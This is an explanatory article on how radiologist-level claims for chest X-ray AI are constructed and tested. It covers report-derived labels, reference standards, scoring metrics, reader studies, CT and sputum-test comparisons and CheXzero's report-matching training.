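# Radiologist-level claims for chest X-ray AI: labels, benchmarks, reader studies and performance at other hospitals

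## What a claim of radiologist-level performance consists of

A chest X-ray, or chest radiograph, is an image of the lungs, heart, ribs and spine made by passing a small dose of radiation through the chest onto a detector. It is the most common imaging examination in medicine, with about two billion performed a year according to *CheXNet* (Rajpurkar, Irvin and colleagues, 2017). Radiologists, the doctors who specialise in reading medical images, look at each X-ray and write a report on it.

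Since 2017 several research groups have reported that an AI system reads chest X-rays as well as radiologists do. *CheXthought* (Sharma, Long and colleagues, 2026) reports that by early 2026 the US Food and Drug Administration had cleared more than 35 AI devices for chest X-rays, and developers had released ten open vision-language models (systems that take images and text together) for the same purpose. The phrase "as well as radiologists" summarizes the result of an experiment, and two groups that use it may have run quite different experiments.

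### The image, the report and the difficulty of reading

Tissues that absorb more X-rays appear whiter on the image, so bone is white, muscle and fat are grey, and the air in the lungs is black. Disease becomes visible where it changes this pattern. Fluid around the lung (pleural effusion) whitens the bottom of the lung field, and a collapsed lung (pneumothorax) leaves a dark area of free air beside it. Radiologists call a visible abnormality like these a finding. Most images are frontal views, with the beam passing from back to front or front to back, and sometimes there is also a side (lateral) view.

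Radiology reports have a fairly standard layout. Tiu, Talius and colleagues (2022), in *Expert-level detection of pathologies from unannotated chest X-ray images*, list six sections: the examination, the indication (why the doctor ordered it), the technique, the comparison with earlier images, the findings, and the impression, which is a short summary of the rest. A report answers a clinical question and does not list everything visible in the image. For *Analyzing Information Disparities across Modalities in Mortality Prediction*, a radiologist reviewed 40 random image-report pairs and found effusions, emphysema and enlarged hearts that the reports did not mention, or covered only with a phrase such as "stable findings". Most of the omissions were routine, such as medical devices and age-related changes, but some mattered clinically.

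A chest X-ray is hard to read partly because it flattens a three-dimensional chest. Structures along the beam's path overlap, so the heart or a rib can hide a nodule, according to *Automated chest X-ray disease screening using large language models*. The collarbones and ribs often cover the top of the lungs, which Cardoso, Ferreira and colleagues (2025) put first in a list of commonly missed areas. Most findings that radiologists miss are ones they failed to see, rather than ones they saw and misjudged, according to *Commonly Missed Findings on Chest Radiographs* (2022).

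Different diseases can also look the same on a chest X-ray. Pneumonia is the standard example. Its appearance is often vague and can resemble that of other diseases or harmless changes.

Radiologists disagree more about some findings than others. Sharma and colleagues recruited 501 radiologists and trainees in 71 countries and measured agreement on 22,712 X-rays that at least two of them had read. They used Fleiss' kappa, which is 1 when readers always agree and 0 when they agree no more often than chance. Kappa was 0.92 for pneumothorax and 0.90 for pleural effusion, but 0.44 for lung opacity (any abnormal white area in the lung) and 0.30 for pneumonia. The researchers attribute low agreement more to loose definitions than to rarity. Fractures were rare in their collection, yet kappa for them was 0.70, because a broken bone looks distinctive. Some of the disagreement may be about wording,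 since the researchers took the findings from what readers said aloud, and two readers can name the same shadow differently.

Kappa also rose with experience, from 0.68 among second-year trainees to 0.79 among fully qualified radiologists. *Interpretation of Thoracic Radiography Shows Large Discrepancies* estimated that roughly 20 to 30% of effusions, pneumonias and pneumothoraces in an emergency department were potentially missed by radiology trainees but reported by at least one board-certified radiologist.

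"Radiologist level" therefore covers a fairly narrow range of performance for a collapsed lung and a wide one for pneumonia, the subject of the first prominent claim.

### Six things that every claim fixes

Rajpurkar and colleagues made that claim in a paper short enough to examine in full. Anyone who makes such a claim has to decide the same six things.

1. A model. CheXNet is a neural network with 121 layers that takes a frontal X-ray and returns a probability of pneumonia. It learned from 98,637 images whose labels software had extracted from the written reports. How much human work goes into such labels, and how much remains when later developers drop them and train on the reports directly?

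2. A set of test images. Rajpurkar and colleagues used 420 images from 389 patients. None of these patients appeared in the training data, but all came from the same public collection. Would the score hold at a hospital that supplied no training images? Is it as good for every group of patients and every finding as it is on average? And where a model answers written questions about an image, could it get them right from the wording alone?

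3. A reference standard, meaning whatever counts as the correct answer. CheXNet had no outside standard such as a CT scan. Rajpurkar and colleagues scored each radiologist, and the model, against the answers of every other reader in turn, and for this purpose the model counted as a reader. How far can opinion serve as truth where opinions differ as much as they do on pneumonia?

4. A group of human readers. Four radiologists at Stanford University, with 4, 7, 25 and 28 years of experience, labelled the 420 images. One was a chest specialist. They had no information about the patients. An experiment in which radiologists read a fixed set of images and receive a score is a reader study, and its outcome depends on who takes part and on what they can see compared with an ordinary working day.

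5. A score. CheXNet and the radiologists received an F1 score, one of several measures in common use. Could a different measure have changed the order?

6. A rule for declaring a match or a win. Rajpurkar and colleagues drew 10,000 random samples from the test images, with replacement, and computed the difference between the model's F1 and the radiologists' average F1 each time (a procedure that statisticians call the bootstrap). The middle 95% of those differences formed a confidence interval. It lay above zero, and they declared that the model exceeded the average radiologist.

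Tiu and colleagues used a similar interval, which included zero, to conclude that their model was comparable to radiologists. But an interval can also include zero because the test set is too small to detect a real difference. To address this, researchers can use a non-inferiority test, in which they decide in advance how much worse the model may be and then check whether the data rule out a larger gap.

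A claim that is sound on all six points still covers only performance on a test. Trials in routine care are needed to find out whether radiologists or patients do better once a hospital installs the tool.

### Five collections of images

Most of the studies draw on the same few public datasets, which *Artificial intelligence for chest radiography* (Matsuo, Nishio and colleagues, 2026) reviews. Rajpurkar and colleagues used ChestX-ray14, a US National Institutes of Health dataset of 112,120 frontal images of 30,805 patients. CheXpert holds 224,316 images of 65,240 patients at Stanford Hospital and comes with a separate 500-image test set that radiologists labelled by hand. MIMIC-CXR pairs 377,110 images from the Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston with 227,835 full reports. PadChest holds more than 160,000 images of about 67,000 patients in Spain, with reports in Spanish. VinDr-CXR,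 from Vietnam, has only 18,000 frontal images, but radiologists labelled all of them, whereas most labels in the other four datasets come from software that reads the reports.

### The scores

Suppose 50 of the 500 images in a test set show the finding. A model flags 85 images, of which 40 show the finding and 45 do not.

| | Finding present | Finding absent |
|---|---|---|
| Model answers yes | 40 | 45 |
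| Model answers no | 10 | 405 |

Sensitivity is the share of images with the finding that the model flags, here 40 of 50, or 0.80. Specificity is the share of images without the finding that the model does not flag, here 405 of 450, or 0.90. Precision is the share of flagged images that have the finding, here 40 of 85, or 0.47.

Accuracy is a poor summary here. The model is right on 445 of 500 images, or 0.89, but a program that always answered "no" would get 0.90. For this reason, *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* (Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues, 2026) uses balanced accuracy, the mean of sensitivity and specificity. On that measure the model gets 0.85 and any constant answer gets 0.50.

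F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and sensitivity, an average that sits closer to the lower of the two:

F1 = 2 × (0.47 × 0.80) / (0.47 + 0.80) = 0.59

The 405 images that the model rightly cleared do not enter into it. They do enter into the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which is the correlation between the yes-or-no answers and the truth. It runs from −1 through 0, for answers unrelated to the truth, to 1, for perfect answers:

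MCC = (40 × 405 − 45 × 10) / √(85 × 50 × 450 × 415) = 15,750 / 28,172 = 0.56

F1 and MCC both depend on how common the finding is. If the same 50 positive images are mixed with 4,950 negative ones instead of 450, and sensitivity and specificity stay at 0.80 and 0.90, the model produces 495 false positives. Precision falls to 0.07, F1 to 0.14 and MCC to 0.23, even though the model has not changed. Researchers often use an enriched test set, in which findings are more common than in ordinary practice, because otherwise radiologists would have to read thousands of normal images to see a few dozen abnormal ones. That is reasonable, but F1 scores from different test sets cannot be compared, and a model and the radiologists it is compared with have to be tested on the same images.

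All of the scores so far require a yes or a no, but a model usually returns a probability, so someone has to choose the threshold above which it counts as a yes. With a lower threshold, the example model may catch 45 of the 50 positive images but also raise 135 false alarms, which is a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.70. Each such pair is an operating point. The ROC (receiver operating characteristic) curve plots the operating points for all thresholds, with sensitivity on the vertical axis and the false-alarm rate, 1 minus specificity, on the horizontal.

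The area under this curve, or AUC, is the chance that the model gives a random image with the finding a higher probability than a random image without it. The example has 50 × 450 = 22,500 such pairs. An AUC of 0.90 would mean that the model ranks 20,250 of them correctly. Guessing would give an AUC of 0.50. The AUC requires no threshold and does not depend on how common the finding is, so it does not determine how many false alarms a clinic would get on an ordinary day.

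A radiologist who answers yes or no has one operating point rather than a curve, and so has no AUC to compare with the model's. For this reason, Tiu and colleagues leave the radiologists' AUC blank in their results. The usual solution is to draw the model's curve and mark each radiologist as a dot on the same plot. If the curve passes above the dot, the model catches more cases than that radiologist at the same rate of false alarms. The alternative is to fix a threshold for the model and compare F1 or MCC, but the result then depends on the threshold. Tiu and colleagues chose the threshold that gave the best MCC on a separate set of labelled images. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Demographic Bias of Expert-Level Vision-Language Foundation Models in Medical Imaging*, worked mainly with the same model but chose the threshold that maximised Youden's J, which is sensitivity plus specificity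 minus 1 (0.70 in the example).

### The claim from 2017 to 2026

The National Institutes of Health dataset appeared in 2017, and CheXNet followed in November of that year. In 2018 Rajpurkar and colleagues compared a successor, CheXNeXt, with practising radiologists. Stanford released CheXpert in 2019 as an open competition, which gave developers a common test set with radiologists' answers. All of these efforts relied on training labels for each finding.

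Meanwhile, researchers were trying to train models on the reports themselves. ConVIRT, in 2020, trained on X-rays paired with their reports but still needed some labelled images to classify anything. In 2021 OpenAI published CLIP, a model trained on ordinary pictures and their captions. Tiu and colleagues adapted it to chest X-rays as CheXzero, published in September 2022. CheXzero was trained to match X-rays with their reports. To look for a finding, it compares the image with two short phrases, such as "consolidation" and "no consolidation", and picks the one that fits better. This is called zero-shot classification because it needs no labelled examples of the finding for training.

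After that the task changed. In January 2024 *A Vision-Language Foundation Model to Enhance Efficiency of Chest X-ray Interpretation* introduced CheXagent, which drafts whole reports. Eight radiologists, four of them trainees, tried editing its drafts. *ReXVQA*, a large set of questions about chest X-rays, followed in June 2025. In its reader study, three human readers and a range of AI models answered questions on 200 cases. In April 2026 Sharma and colleagues had three radiologists grade written reasoning about 300 X-rays without knowing whether a doctor or one of three AI models (GPT 5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and MedGemma 1.5) had written it. Two months later Lotfinia and colleagues tested eight openly available systems by keeping each question the same and swapping, masking or removing the X-ray. They also had three radiologists read the same altered images.

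## Where the labels and the correct answers come from

Developers of chest X-ray AI need correct answers for both training and testing. In training, the model adjusts its output towards a label for each image. In testing, researchers score the model against a reference standard. The labels and the reference standard often come from different sources. For CheXNet, software produced the training labels and radiologists provided the reference standard.

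Wrong labels also affect training and testing differently. A model trained on 200,000 images can tolerate many wrong labels if the mistakes are random, because nothing in the images predicts them. Wrong answers in the test set, however, directly affect the score. If both sets contain the same kind of mistake, the model learns it and is then marked correct for repeating it.

### How software turns a report into labels

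Labelling X-rays by hand is slow and expensive because it requires medical training. The makers of the large public datasets therefore wrote programs that extract labels from the reports radiologists had already written.

Wang, Peng and colleagues (2017), in *ChestX-ray8*, describe the program that labeled the National Institutes of Health (NIH) dataset, which started with eight findings and later grew to 14 as ChestX-ray14. Two existing tools search the findings and impression sections of each report for names of diseases. The program then discards mentions that the radiologist denied or doubted. Simple text patterns do this badly when a sentence contains a list. In "clear of focal airspace disease, pneumothorax, or pleural effusion", a simple pattern may negate only the first item and record the other two as diagnoses. Wang and colleagues instead parsed each sentence into a graph of grammatical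 relations and wrote their rules on the graph, so that "clear of" negates all three. Because the program also discards uncertain mentions, an X-ray with a possible pneumonia got the same pneumonia label as one with no pneumonia.

The researchers had no hand-labelled reports of their own to check the result, so they ran the program on OpenI, a smaller public collection of reports from Indiana. Its precision was 0.90 and its sensitivity 0.91 over all labels. For pneumonia the precision was 0.66, meaning that about a third of the pneumonia labels did not match the report, although only 40 of the reports had pneumonia. The check tested whether the labels matched the text of the reports, without anyone looking at the X-rays.

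Irvin, Rajpurkar and colleagues (2019), in *CheXpert*, built a second program for Stanford's reports. It works on the impression section in three steps:

1. It finds every mention of 14 observations, using a long list of phrases that radiologists had compiled.
2. It classifies each mention by applying three sets of rules in order: phrases of doubt, then negations, then further phrases of doubt. A mention that matches no rule counts as positive. The order matters for a phrase like "cannot exclude pneumothorax". A rule that treats "exclude" as a negation would mark the pneumothorax as absent, but the rule for "cannot exclude" comes first and marks it as uncertain.
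3. It combines the mentions. One positive mention makes the label positive. Failing that, one uncertain mention makes it uncertain, and failing that, one negative mention makes it negative. A finding that the impression omits gets a blank.

For example, one report described a pattern in the lungs that might be an unusual infection or old scarring, and ruled out consolidation (lung tissue filled with fluid or pus). The program labeled lung opacity positive, pneumonia uncertain and consolidation negative, and left enlarged heart blank.

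Irvin and colleagues compared the two programs on 1,000 Stanford reports that two radiologists had labelled by hand. Their own program had the higher F1 score on every finding that both covered. The gap was largest for recognizing uncertain and negated findings. For uncertain pneumothorax, for example, their program scored 0.76 and the NIH program 0.17. Some of the difference arises because the NIH program was not designed around Stanford's reports.

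In the CheXpert training data, 15,658 studies have an uncertain pneumonia label and only 4,576 have a positive one, so developers have to decide what to do with uncertain labels. The best choice seems to depend on the finding. For atelectasis (partial collapse of lung tissue), counting uncertain labels as positive gave an AUC of 0.858, and counting them as negative gave 0.811. For consolidation, counting them as negative gave the higher AUC, though that difference may be due to chance. Irvin and colleagues suspect that the reason is how radiologists write reports. "Possible atelectasis" usually means that the radiologist thinks it is there. For reports that contained "atelectasis versus consolidation", radiologists who looked at the image often chose atelectasis.

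*CheXbert* (2020) reports that the same program also labelled MIMIC-CXR. CheXbert is one of a later generation of labellers, neural networks that learn first from the rule-based program's output and then from a smaller number of expert labels.

### How well the labels match the images

Even a program that interpreted every sentence correctly would capture only what the radiologist wrote. In *Exploring large scale public medical image datasets* (2019), the radiologist Luke Oakden-Rayner visually checked the labels of about 700 images from ChestX-ray14 and a dataset of arm X-rays. For ChestX-ray14, the share of positive labels he could confirm was mostly 10 to 30% lower than the figures published with the dataset. He was one reader without the patients' histories, so some of the gap could be ordinary disagreement between radiologists.

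Other problems he found are harder to explain that way. Many images labelled as pneumothorax (a collapsed lung) showed a chest drain, the tube doctors insert to treat it. A model could do well on these images by detecting the drain, but the patients who most need an alert are those without a drain. Images labelled as emphysema included both the lung disease and subcutaneous emphysema, which is air trapped under the skin.

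In an earlier blog post, Oakden-Rayner described a simple model he had trained on the dataset's labels to detect lung opacity. It reached an AUC of about 0.7. When he looked at how the model had sorted the images, he found almost no opacities in the "opacity" group and many severely abnormal lungs in the "no opacity" group. The AUC did not reflect this because the same program had labelled the test images, with the same errors.

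Labels in the newer datasets, CheXpert and MIMIC-CXR, also contain errors. In *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), two experts each reviewed 120 images from each dataset. They rejected 61 and 60 of the CheXpert labels, and 58 and 49 of the MIMIC-CXR labels. The researchers stratified the sample, so these rejection rates don't apply to the datasets as a whole. The written report supported the expert for 64 of the 70 CheXpert images on which at least one expert had rejected the label. In those cases the labeling program had misread a correct report, often by missing a negation.

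Jain, Nguyen and colleagues (2021), in *VisualCheXbert*, measured how much labels taken from reports differ from labels taken from images, even when a radiologist reads the reports. One radiologist labelled the impressions of the 500 reports in the CheXpert test set, and five others had labelled the images. The kappa between the two sets of labels was at most 0.61 for pleural effusion, 0.49 for edema (fluid in the lung tissue) and 0.34 for an enlarged heart, even when every uncertain report label was counted as agreeing with the image label. It reached 0.74 only for tubes, pacemakers and other devices.

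Some of this disagreement comes from the instructions. The radiologist with the reports marked only the most specific finding, and left "lung opacity" blank if the report mentioned edema, whereas the five with the images marked both. The two sides also had different information. A radiologist writing a report usually has earlier images and the patient's history, while the five saw only the new image. One report mentioned "decreased pulmonary edema", but the five did not see any edema. In 65 of the 500 studies, the report mentioned a pleural effusion and the image panel saw none. In another 101, the panel saw an enlarged heart that the impression did not mention. Jain and colleagues attribute this partly to intensive care, where patients have repeated X-rays and radiologists do not mention the enlarged heart each time.

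Similarly, in *Caveats in Generating Medical Imaging Labels from Radiology Reports* (2019), one group of radiologists labelled 1,000 studies from the images and another group labelled them from the reports. In 194 studies, the report described an abnormality but the radiologists reading the images found none. It is unclear which was right. For example, a small effusion that a radiologist has followed for a week is probably there, even if colleagues cannot see it on today's image.

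Models can still outperform the labels they learn from. Irvin and colleagues scored their model and the report-derived labels against the panel of five radiologists and plotted the results together. For four of five findings, the labels fell on or below the model's curve, even when every uncertain label was counted as correct. The scattered errors had largely cancelled out in training, but errors that follow a pattern in the image, like those involving chest drains, do not.

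### Reports, votes and discussions as the reference standard

The easiest reference standard to obtain is the report-derived labels themselves, which ChestX-ray14 uses for its test set. Irvin and colleagues criticized the dataset as a benchmark for this reason. A recent result suggests that bad test labels can also make a model look worse than it is. In *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026) trained two models on ChestX-ray14 and tested them on held-out images from the same dataset and on images from Vietnam that five radiologists had labelled by consensus. Models usually do worse at a new hospital, but one model's average AUC over ten findings rose from 0.829 on the held-out images to 0.893 on the Vietnamese ones, and the other's rose by a similar amount. The researchers consider this consistent with cleaner labels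 in Vietnam, though the Vietnamese cases may also have been easier.

Eight board-certified radiologists labeled CheXpert's test set of 500 studies from 500 randomly chosen patients, marking each finding as present, likely, unlikely or absent. Irvin and colleagues then reduced these marks to yes or no. The majority vote of five radiologists became the reference standard, and the other three served as the human benchmark, so no radiologist was scored against their own answers.

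The results also show that a majority vote can improve on individual readers. For enlarged heart, edema and pleural effusion, the model's curve passed above each of the three benchmark radiologists but not above their majority vote. A vote removes one reader's mistake, but it also discards a correct finding, such as a subtle fracture, that only one reader noticed.

Discussion among radiologists can keep a fracture from being left out of the labels. *Developing Deep Learning Models for Chest X-rays with Adjudicated Image Labels* (Steiner and Shetty, 2019) describes how Google relabelled part of ChestX-ray14 using a procedure called adjudication. Three radiologists reviewed each image, then resolved their disagreements in an online discussion. The discussion was anonymous so that a senior colleague's opinion would not carry extra weight. Google published the resulting labels for 4,374 images.

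Four other radiologists read the test images for comparison, and Google's models performed at about their level on all four findings. But the radiologists caught about 79% of pneumothoraces in ChestX-ray14 and only 52% in a set from Apollo Hospitals in India. *Chest Radiograph Interpretation with Deep Learning Models* (Majkowska, Mittal and colleagues, 2019) reports a similar drop for the models on nodules and masses, with an AUC of 0.91 in ChestX-ray14 and 0.72 in the Indian set.

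Duggan, Reicher and colleagues (2021), in *Improving reference standards for validation of AI-based radiography*, tested whether a different panel would reach the same labels through discussion. They had two separate panels of three radiologists label the same 1,100 X-rays and measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which, like kappa, is 1 for perfect agreement and around 0 for agreement no better than chance.

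| Finding | Two single readers | Two panels, majority vote | Two panels, after discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enlarged heart | 0.51 | 0.66 | 0.68 |
| Fracture | 0.51 | 0.64 | 0.74 |
| Airspace opacity | 0.44 | 0.62 | 0.61 |
| Pneumothorax | 0.37 | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| Edema (moderate or worse) | 0.23 | 0.30 | 0.44 |
| Nodule | 0.18 | 0.37 | 0.33 |

Voting helped for every finding, and discussion helped further for fractures and edema. Readers who had missed a fracture generally accepted it once a colleague pointed it out. For nodules, neither method brought two panels close to agreement. In one case of suspected pneumothorax, both panels discussed the same image and reached opposite conclusions.

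Two panels can also agree and both be wrong. If they look at the same flat image, they can both miss a nodule behind the heart.

### What an imperfect reference does to the scores

Suppose that 200 of 1,000 patients have pneumonia and the reference panel detects it with a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.90. The panel then labels 240 patients as positive, of whom 160 have pneumonia and 80 do not. It labels 760 as negative, of whom 40 have pneumonia.

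A perfect reader would say yes to exactly the 200 patients with pneumonia. Scored against the panel's answers, this reader finds 160 of 240 positives, a sensitivity of 0.67, and clears 720 of 760 negatives, a specificity of 0.95. The reader's F1 score is 0.73, even though every answer is correct.

Two hypothetical readers are exactly as accurate as the panel. The first reader's mistakes are unrelated to the panel's. The second has similar habits to the panel, gives the same answer on a random half of the patients, and answers independently of it on the rest.

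| Reader | True sensitivity / specificity | Measured sensitivity / specificity | Measured F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 1.00 / 1.00 | 0.67 / 0.95 | 0.73 |
| As accurate as the panel, unrelated mistakes | 0.80 / 0.90 | 0.57 / 0.86 | 0.57 |
| As accurate as the panel, half the answers shared | 0.80 / 0.90 | 0.78 / 0.93 | 0.78 |

The second reader beats the perfect one on F1, and beats the first by 0.21 despite being no better at detecting pneumonia.

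Radiologists in a reader study can get this advantage if they trained under the same conventions as the panel and see the same images, without the patient's history. A model can get it by learning from labels that follow the conventions of the hospital that supplied the panel. It is hard to know who gains more in a particular study. This advantage alone could explain a difference of a few points of F1 between a model and a group of radiologists. A reference standard that draws on something other than the X-ray can avoid the problem.

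### CT and the choice of denominator

A CT scan reconstructs the chest in slices from X-rays taken at many angles, so ribs and the heart no longer hide what lies behind them. In *Diagnostic Performance of Different AI Tools for Chest Radiography*, Ardalı Düzgün, Taşçı and colleagues (2026) used CT to test two commercial tools, which they call vendors A and B, on 1,707 X-rays from a university hospital in Ankara. Each patient had a CT scan within 14 days of the X-ray, or within two days for findings that change quickly, such as effusions. Radiologists first looked for abnormalities on the CT, then checked whether each one was visible on the X-ray.

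They found 3,573 abnormalities on CT, and only 1,981 of them, or 55.4%, were visible on the X-ray. The researchers calculated sensitivity over the visible ones. Their counts also allow a calculation over everything on CT:

| Finding | On CT | Visible on X-ray | Vendor A, of visible | Vendor A, of all on CT | Vendor B, of visible | Vendor B, of all on CT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fracture | 236 | 127 | 76% | 41% | 28% | 15% |
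| Nodule | 783 | 195 | 71% | 18% | 50% | 13% |
| Pleural effusion | 674 | 482 | 84% | 60% | 61% | 44% |
| Pneumothorax | 26 | 20 | 60% | 46% | 85% | 65% |
| Airspace disease | 1,854 | 1,157 | 63% | 39% | 65% | 40% |

The percentages "of all on CT" are lower bounds because, when a tool flagged something the radiologists had judged invisible, the researchers dropped the case instead of counting it as a success.

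Vendor A detected 139 nodules, which is 71% of those visible on the X-rays and 18% of all nodules. The 71% measures how well the software reads what is on an X-ray. The 18% is closer to what a doctor needs to know before telling a patient that a clear X-ray rules out a nodule, but it is too low because 433 of the nodules were smaller than 6 mm. Nodules of that size rarely matter clinically, and the researchers classed them all as invisible. Excluding them leaves 350 nodules, of which vendor A found at least about 40%.

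The radiologists also knew the CT result when they judged what was visible on the X-rays, and a faint shadow is easier to see when you know where it is. Ardalı Düzgün and colleagues acknowledge this and think it made their sensitivity figures too low. They cite an earlier study in which the same algorithm had a sensitivity of 69.6% against a reference based on CT and 82.7% against radiologists' consensus on the X-rays alone.

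CT also reveals false alarms. Vendor B caught 17 of the 20 visible pneumothoraces but raised 383 false alarms among 1,715 negatives, so only 4% of its alerts were correct. Twenty cases are too few to estimate sensitivity precisely, but there are enough negatives to estimate the false-alarm rate reliably.

No radiologists read the X-rays for comparison, so the study does not show whether either tool matches radiologists. Its X-rays are also more abnormal than a hospital's usual mix, because doctors order CT scans for patients they are worried about. *Default-threshold operating-point validation of a commercial chest radiograph AI system* uses the same rule, that a finding must be on CT and visible on the X-ray, at several centres in two countries.

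### Pneumonia against all the clinical evidence

Pneumonia is a harder case because it is an infection and an image shows only its effects on the lung. Hofmeister, Garin and colleagues (2024), in *Validating the accuracy of deep learning for the diagnosis of pneumonia*, used a broader reference standard. They trained a neural network on about 600,000 X-rays from CheXpert, MIMIC-CXR and ChestX-ray14, with labels from the routine reports. Its AUC was 0.985 on held-out images from the same collections.

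They then tested it on 430 patients from two earlier studies of people with suspected pneumonia, one in Geneva and one in Paris. An expert panel had decided afterwards whether each patient had pneumonia, with access to the imaging, laboratory results, clinical record and the patient's outcome. The AUC against the panel's decisions was 0.74 in both groups.

The fall from 0.985 to 0.74 is only partly due to the reference standard. The patients in the test that gave 0.74 came from other hospitals, and doctors had suspected pneumonia in all of them, which makes the negative cases harder than random normal X-rays. The 0.985 may also be too high. Hofmeister and colleagues describe their split between training and test data in terms of images, and if X-rays of the same patient were in both sets, the test was easier. They also count 62,298 pneumonia cases in CheXpert, about three times the number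 of positive and uncertain pneumonia labels combined that Irvin and colleagues list for its training data, so the pneumonia label they trained on was probably much broader than CheXpert's own.

The comparison between readers is more informative because they all assessed the same patients and were scored against the same reference. The table gives the share of patients each reader classified correctly.

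| Reader | Geneva (200 patients) | Paris (230 patients) |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency physicians, X-ray | 64% | 63% |
| Neural network, X-ray | 71% | 73% |
| Senior radiologists, X-ray | 76% and 71% | 71% |
| Radiologists, CT | 79% | 90% |

The network performed about as well as the senior radiologists, so "radiologist level" holds here, but that level is not very high. The network and the senior radiologists were wrong on more than a quarter of patients, though the best radiologist was wrong on just under a quarter. Most of the room for improvement seems to come from the limits of the X-ray itself, since radiologists with CT did better in both groups. Their lead may be somewhat inflated, because the expert panel had access to the CT scans too.

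### Tuberculosis software against sputum tests

For tuberculosis, the reference standard can be a laboratory test of sputum, the mucus a patient coughs up, instead of an image. The laboratory can grow the bacteria in a culture, which takes weeks, or detect their DNA with a test called Xpert, which takes hours. Software and human readers can both be checked against the result, because neither helped produce it.

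*Computer aided detection of tuberculosis on chest radiographs* (Murphy, Habib and colleagues, 2020) scored one product, CAD4TB, against both Xpert results and expert readings. All 5,565 X-rays had Xpert results, and five experts also read 500 of them. With the threshold set to catch 90% of positives, the software had a specificity of 76% against Xpert and 98% against the experts' reading. X-rays can look like tuberculosis in people who do not have it, and flagging those X-rays counts as a false alarm against Xpert.

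Several studies gave human readers the same test. In *Independent evaluation of 12 artificial intelligence solutions for the detection of tuberculosis*, two clinicians read X-rays, and the researchers set each product's threshold to match each clinician's sensitivity. Six of the 12 products were then on par with the more experienced clinician. In *Deep learning, computer-aided radiography reading for tuberculosis*, a study of 317 confirmed cases and 612 controls at an Indian hospital, the software qXR had a sensitivity of 71% and the radiologists 56%. The researchers chose the software's threshold on the same patients they tested it on, which slightly inflates its results, and they made no such adjustment for the radiologists.

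Another comparison of 12 products, *Computer-aided detection of tuberculosis from chest radiographs in a tuberculosis prevalence survey* (Qin, Van der Walt and colleagues, 2024), was done in South Africa, which has high rates of both tuberculosis and HIV. It tested the products on 258 people with laboratory-confirmed tuberculosis and 516 without. The best two had AUCs near 0.9, and three were below 0.8. A buyer therefore can't judge a particular product from a general claim that "AI" matches radiologists on tuberculosis.

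Sputum tests are imperfect too. Qin and colleagues counted people as positive if either culture or Xpert found the bacteria. Of the 258 positives, 57 had a negative culture and 38 had a negative Xpert result. A test can only detect bacteria that are in the sample, and some people cannot produce a sample. *PET–CT benchmarked detection and 5-year progression of asymptomatic tuberculosis* describes four people with culture-confirmed tuberculosis whose first Xpert test was negative or who could not cough up any sputum unaided.

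The South African survey also requested sputum from only 9,066 of the 35,191 people screened, those who had symptoms or an X-ray that a physician considered abnormal. It therefore missed anyone who had tuberculosis with no symptoms and a clear X-ray. Software is most likely to miss those cases, so the study's sensitivities are probably higher than they would be in the whole population.

The World Health Organization (WHO, 2021) made a conditional recommendation that software may replace human readers in screening for tuberculosis in people aged 15 and over, and rated the certainty of the evidence as low. It based the decision on evaluations of three products. According to the *Summary of the evidence and rationale*, the results could not be pooled across products or studies, so WHO's reviewers reported the sensitivity and specificity of software and human readers as ranges. WHO (2025) kept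 the recommendation.

The 2021 recommendation did not settle which of the many newer products were good enough. In 2024 WHO invited manufacturers to submit their software for independent evaluation, according to *WHO approves six software products for the computer-aided detection of TB*, a notice republished by the European AIDS Treatment Group. The Foundation for Innovative New Diagnostics in Geneva ran the products on its own validation platform, a WHO advisory group reviewed the results, and six products passed.

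## Training on radiology reports instead of manual labels

Tiu and colleagues trained CheXzero to match each X-ray with the report a radiologist had written about it. This training is label-free in the sense that no person or program marks a finding as present or absent, so nobody has to build a labelling program to extract findings from the reports.

### Matching X-rays with reports

The pairs came from MIMIC-CXR, the Boston collection. Tiu and colleagues report 377,110 pairs, which is the number of images in the collection. But they also write that they picked one frontal image from any study with several, and the collection has only 227,835 studies, so the real number of pairs may be well below 377,110.

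They used only the impression from each report. ConVIRT, the 2020 model they built on, had used a random sentence from the whole report each time, and they thought this would make training inconsistent.

Two neural networks process each pair. The image encoder takes the X-ray, shrunk to 224 × 224 pixels, and returns a list of numbers called an embedding. The text encoder turns the impression, up to 77 tokens (words or pieces of words), into another embedding. Cosine similarity measures how close two embeddings are. It is 1 if they point in the same direction, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they point in opposite directions.

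Both encoders started from CLIP's weights, so they had already learned much about shapes, textures and English from ordinary pictures and captions. The 224-pixel image size and the 77-token text limit also came from CLIP. Small abnormalities can disappear at that image size, and Tiu and colleagues list larger images as future work.

Training runs on batches of 64 pairs, but a batch of three is enough to show the calculation. Suppose image 1 shows fluid around the lung and images 2 and 3 are normal, and the encoders currently give these similarities:

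| | Report 1: "Moderate left pleural effusion" | Report 2: "Normal chest" | Report 3: "No acute cardiopulmonary process" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image 1 | 0.30 | 0.22 | 0.20 |
| Image 2 | 0.21 | 0.28 | 0.24 |
| Image 3 | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.27 |

The correct pairs are on the diagonal. The model multiplies every similarity by a scale factor s, here 20, and converts each row into probabilities with the softmax function, which takes the exponential of each number and divides by the sum. The loss for image i is the negative logarithm of the probability of its own report:

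loss(i) = −ln [ exp(s × cᵢᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(s × cᵢⱼ) ]

where cᵢⱼ is the similarity of image i and report j. For image 1 the scaled similarities are 6.0, 4.4 and 4.0. Report 1 gets a probability of 0.75, and the loss is 0.29. Images 2 and 3 give their own reports 0.59 and 0.53, with losses of 0.53 and 0.63. The same calculation down the columns asks which image belongs to each report, and gives losses of 0.24, 0.62 and 0.59. The batch loss is the mean of all six, 0.48. Guessing would give ln 3, or 1.10.

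The training algorithm then changes the weights of both encoders slightly to reduce the loss, which raises the diagonal similarities and lowers the other six. Tiu and colleagues' best run used four passes through the data.

### Detecting a finding with two phrases

After training, the text encoder can embed any phrase. To check an X-ray for atelectasis, CheXzero embeds "atelectasis" and "no atelectasis" and compares the image with both. The softmax of the two similarities gives the probability that the finding is present.

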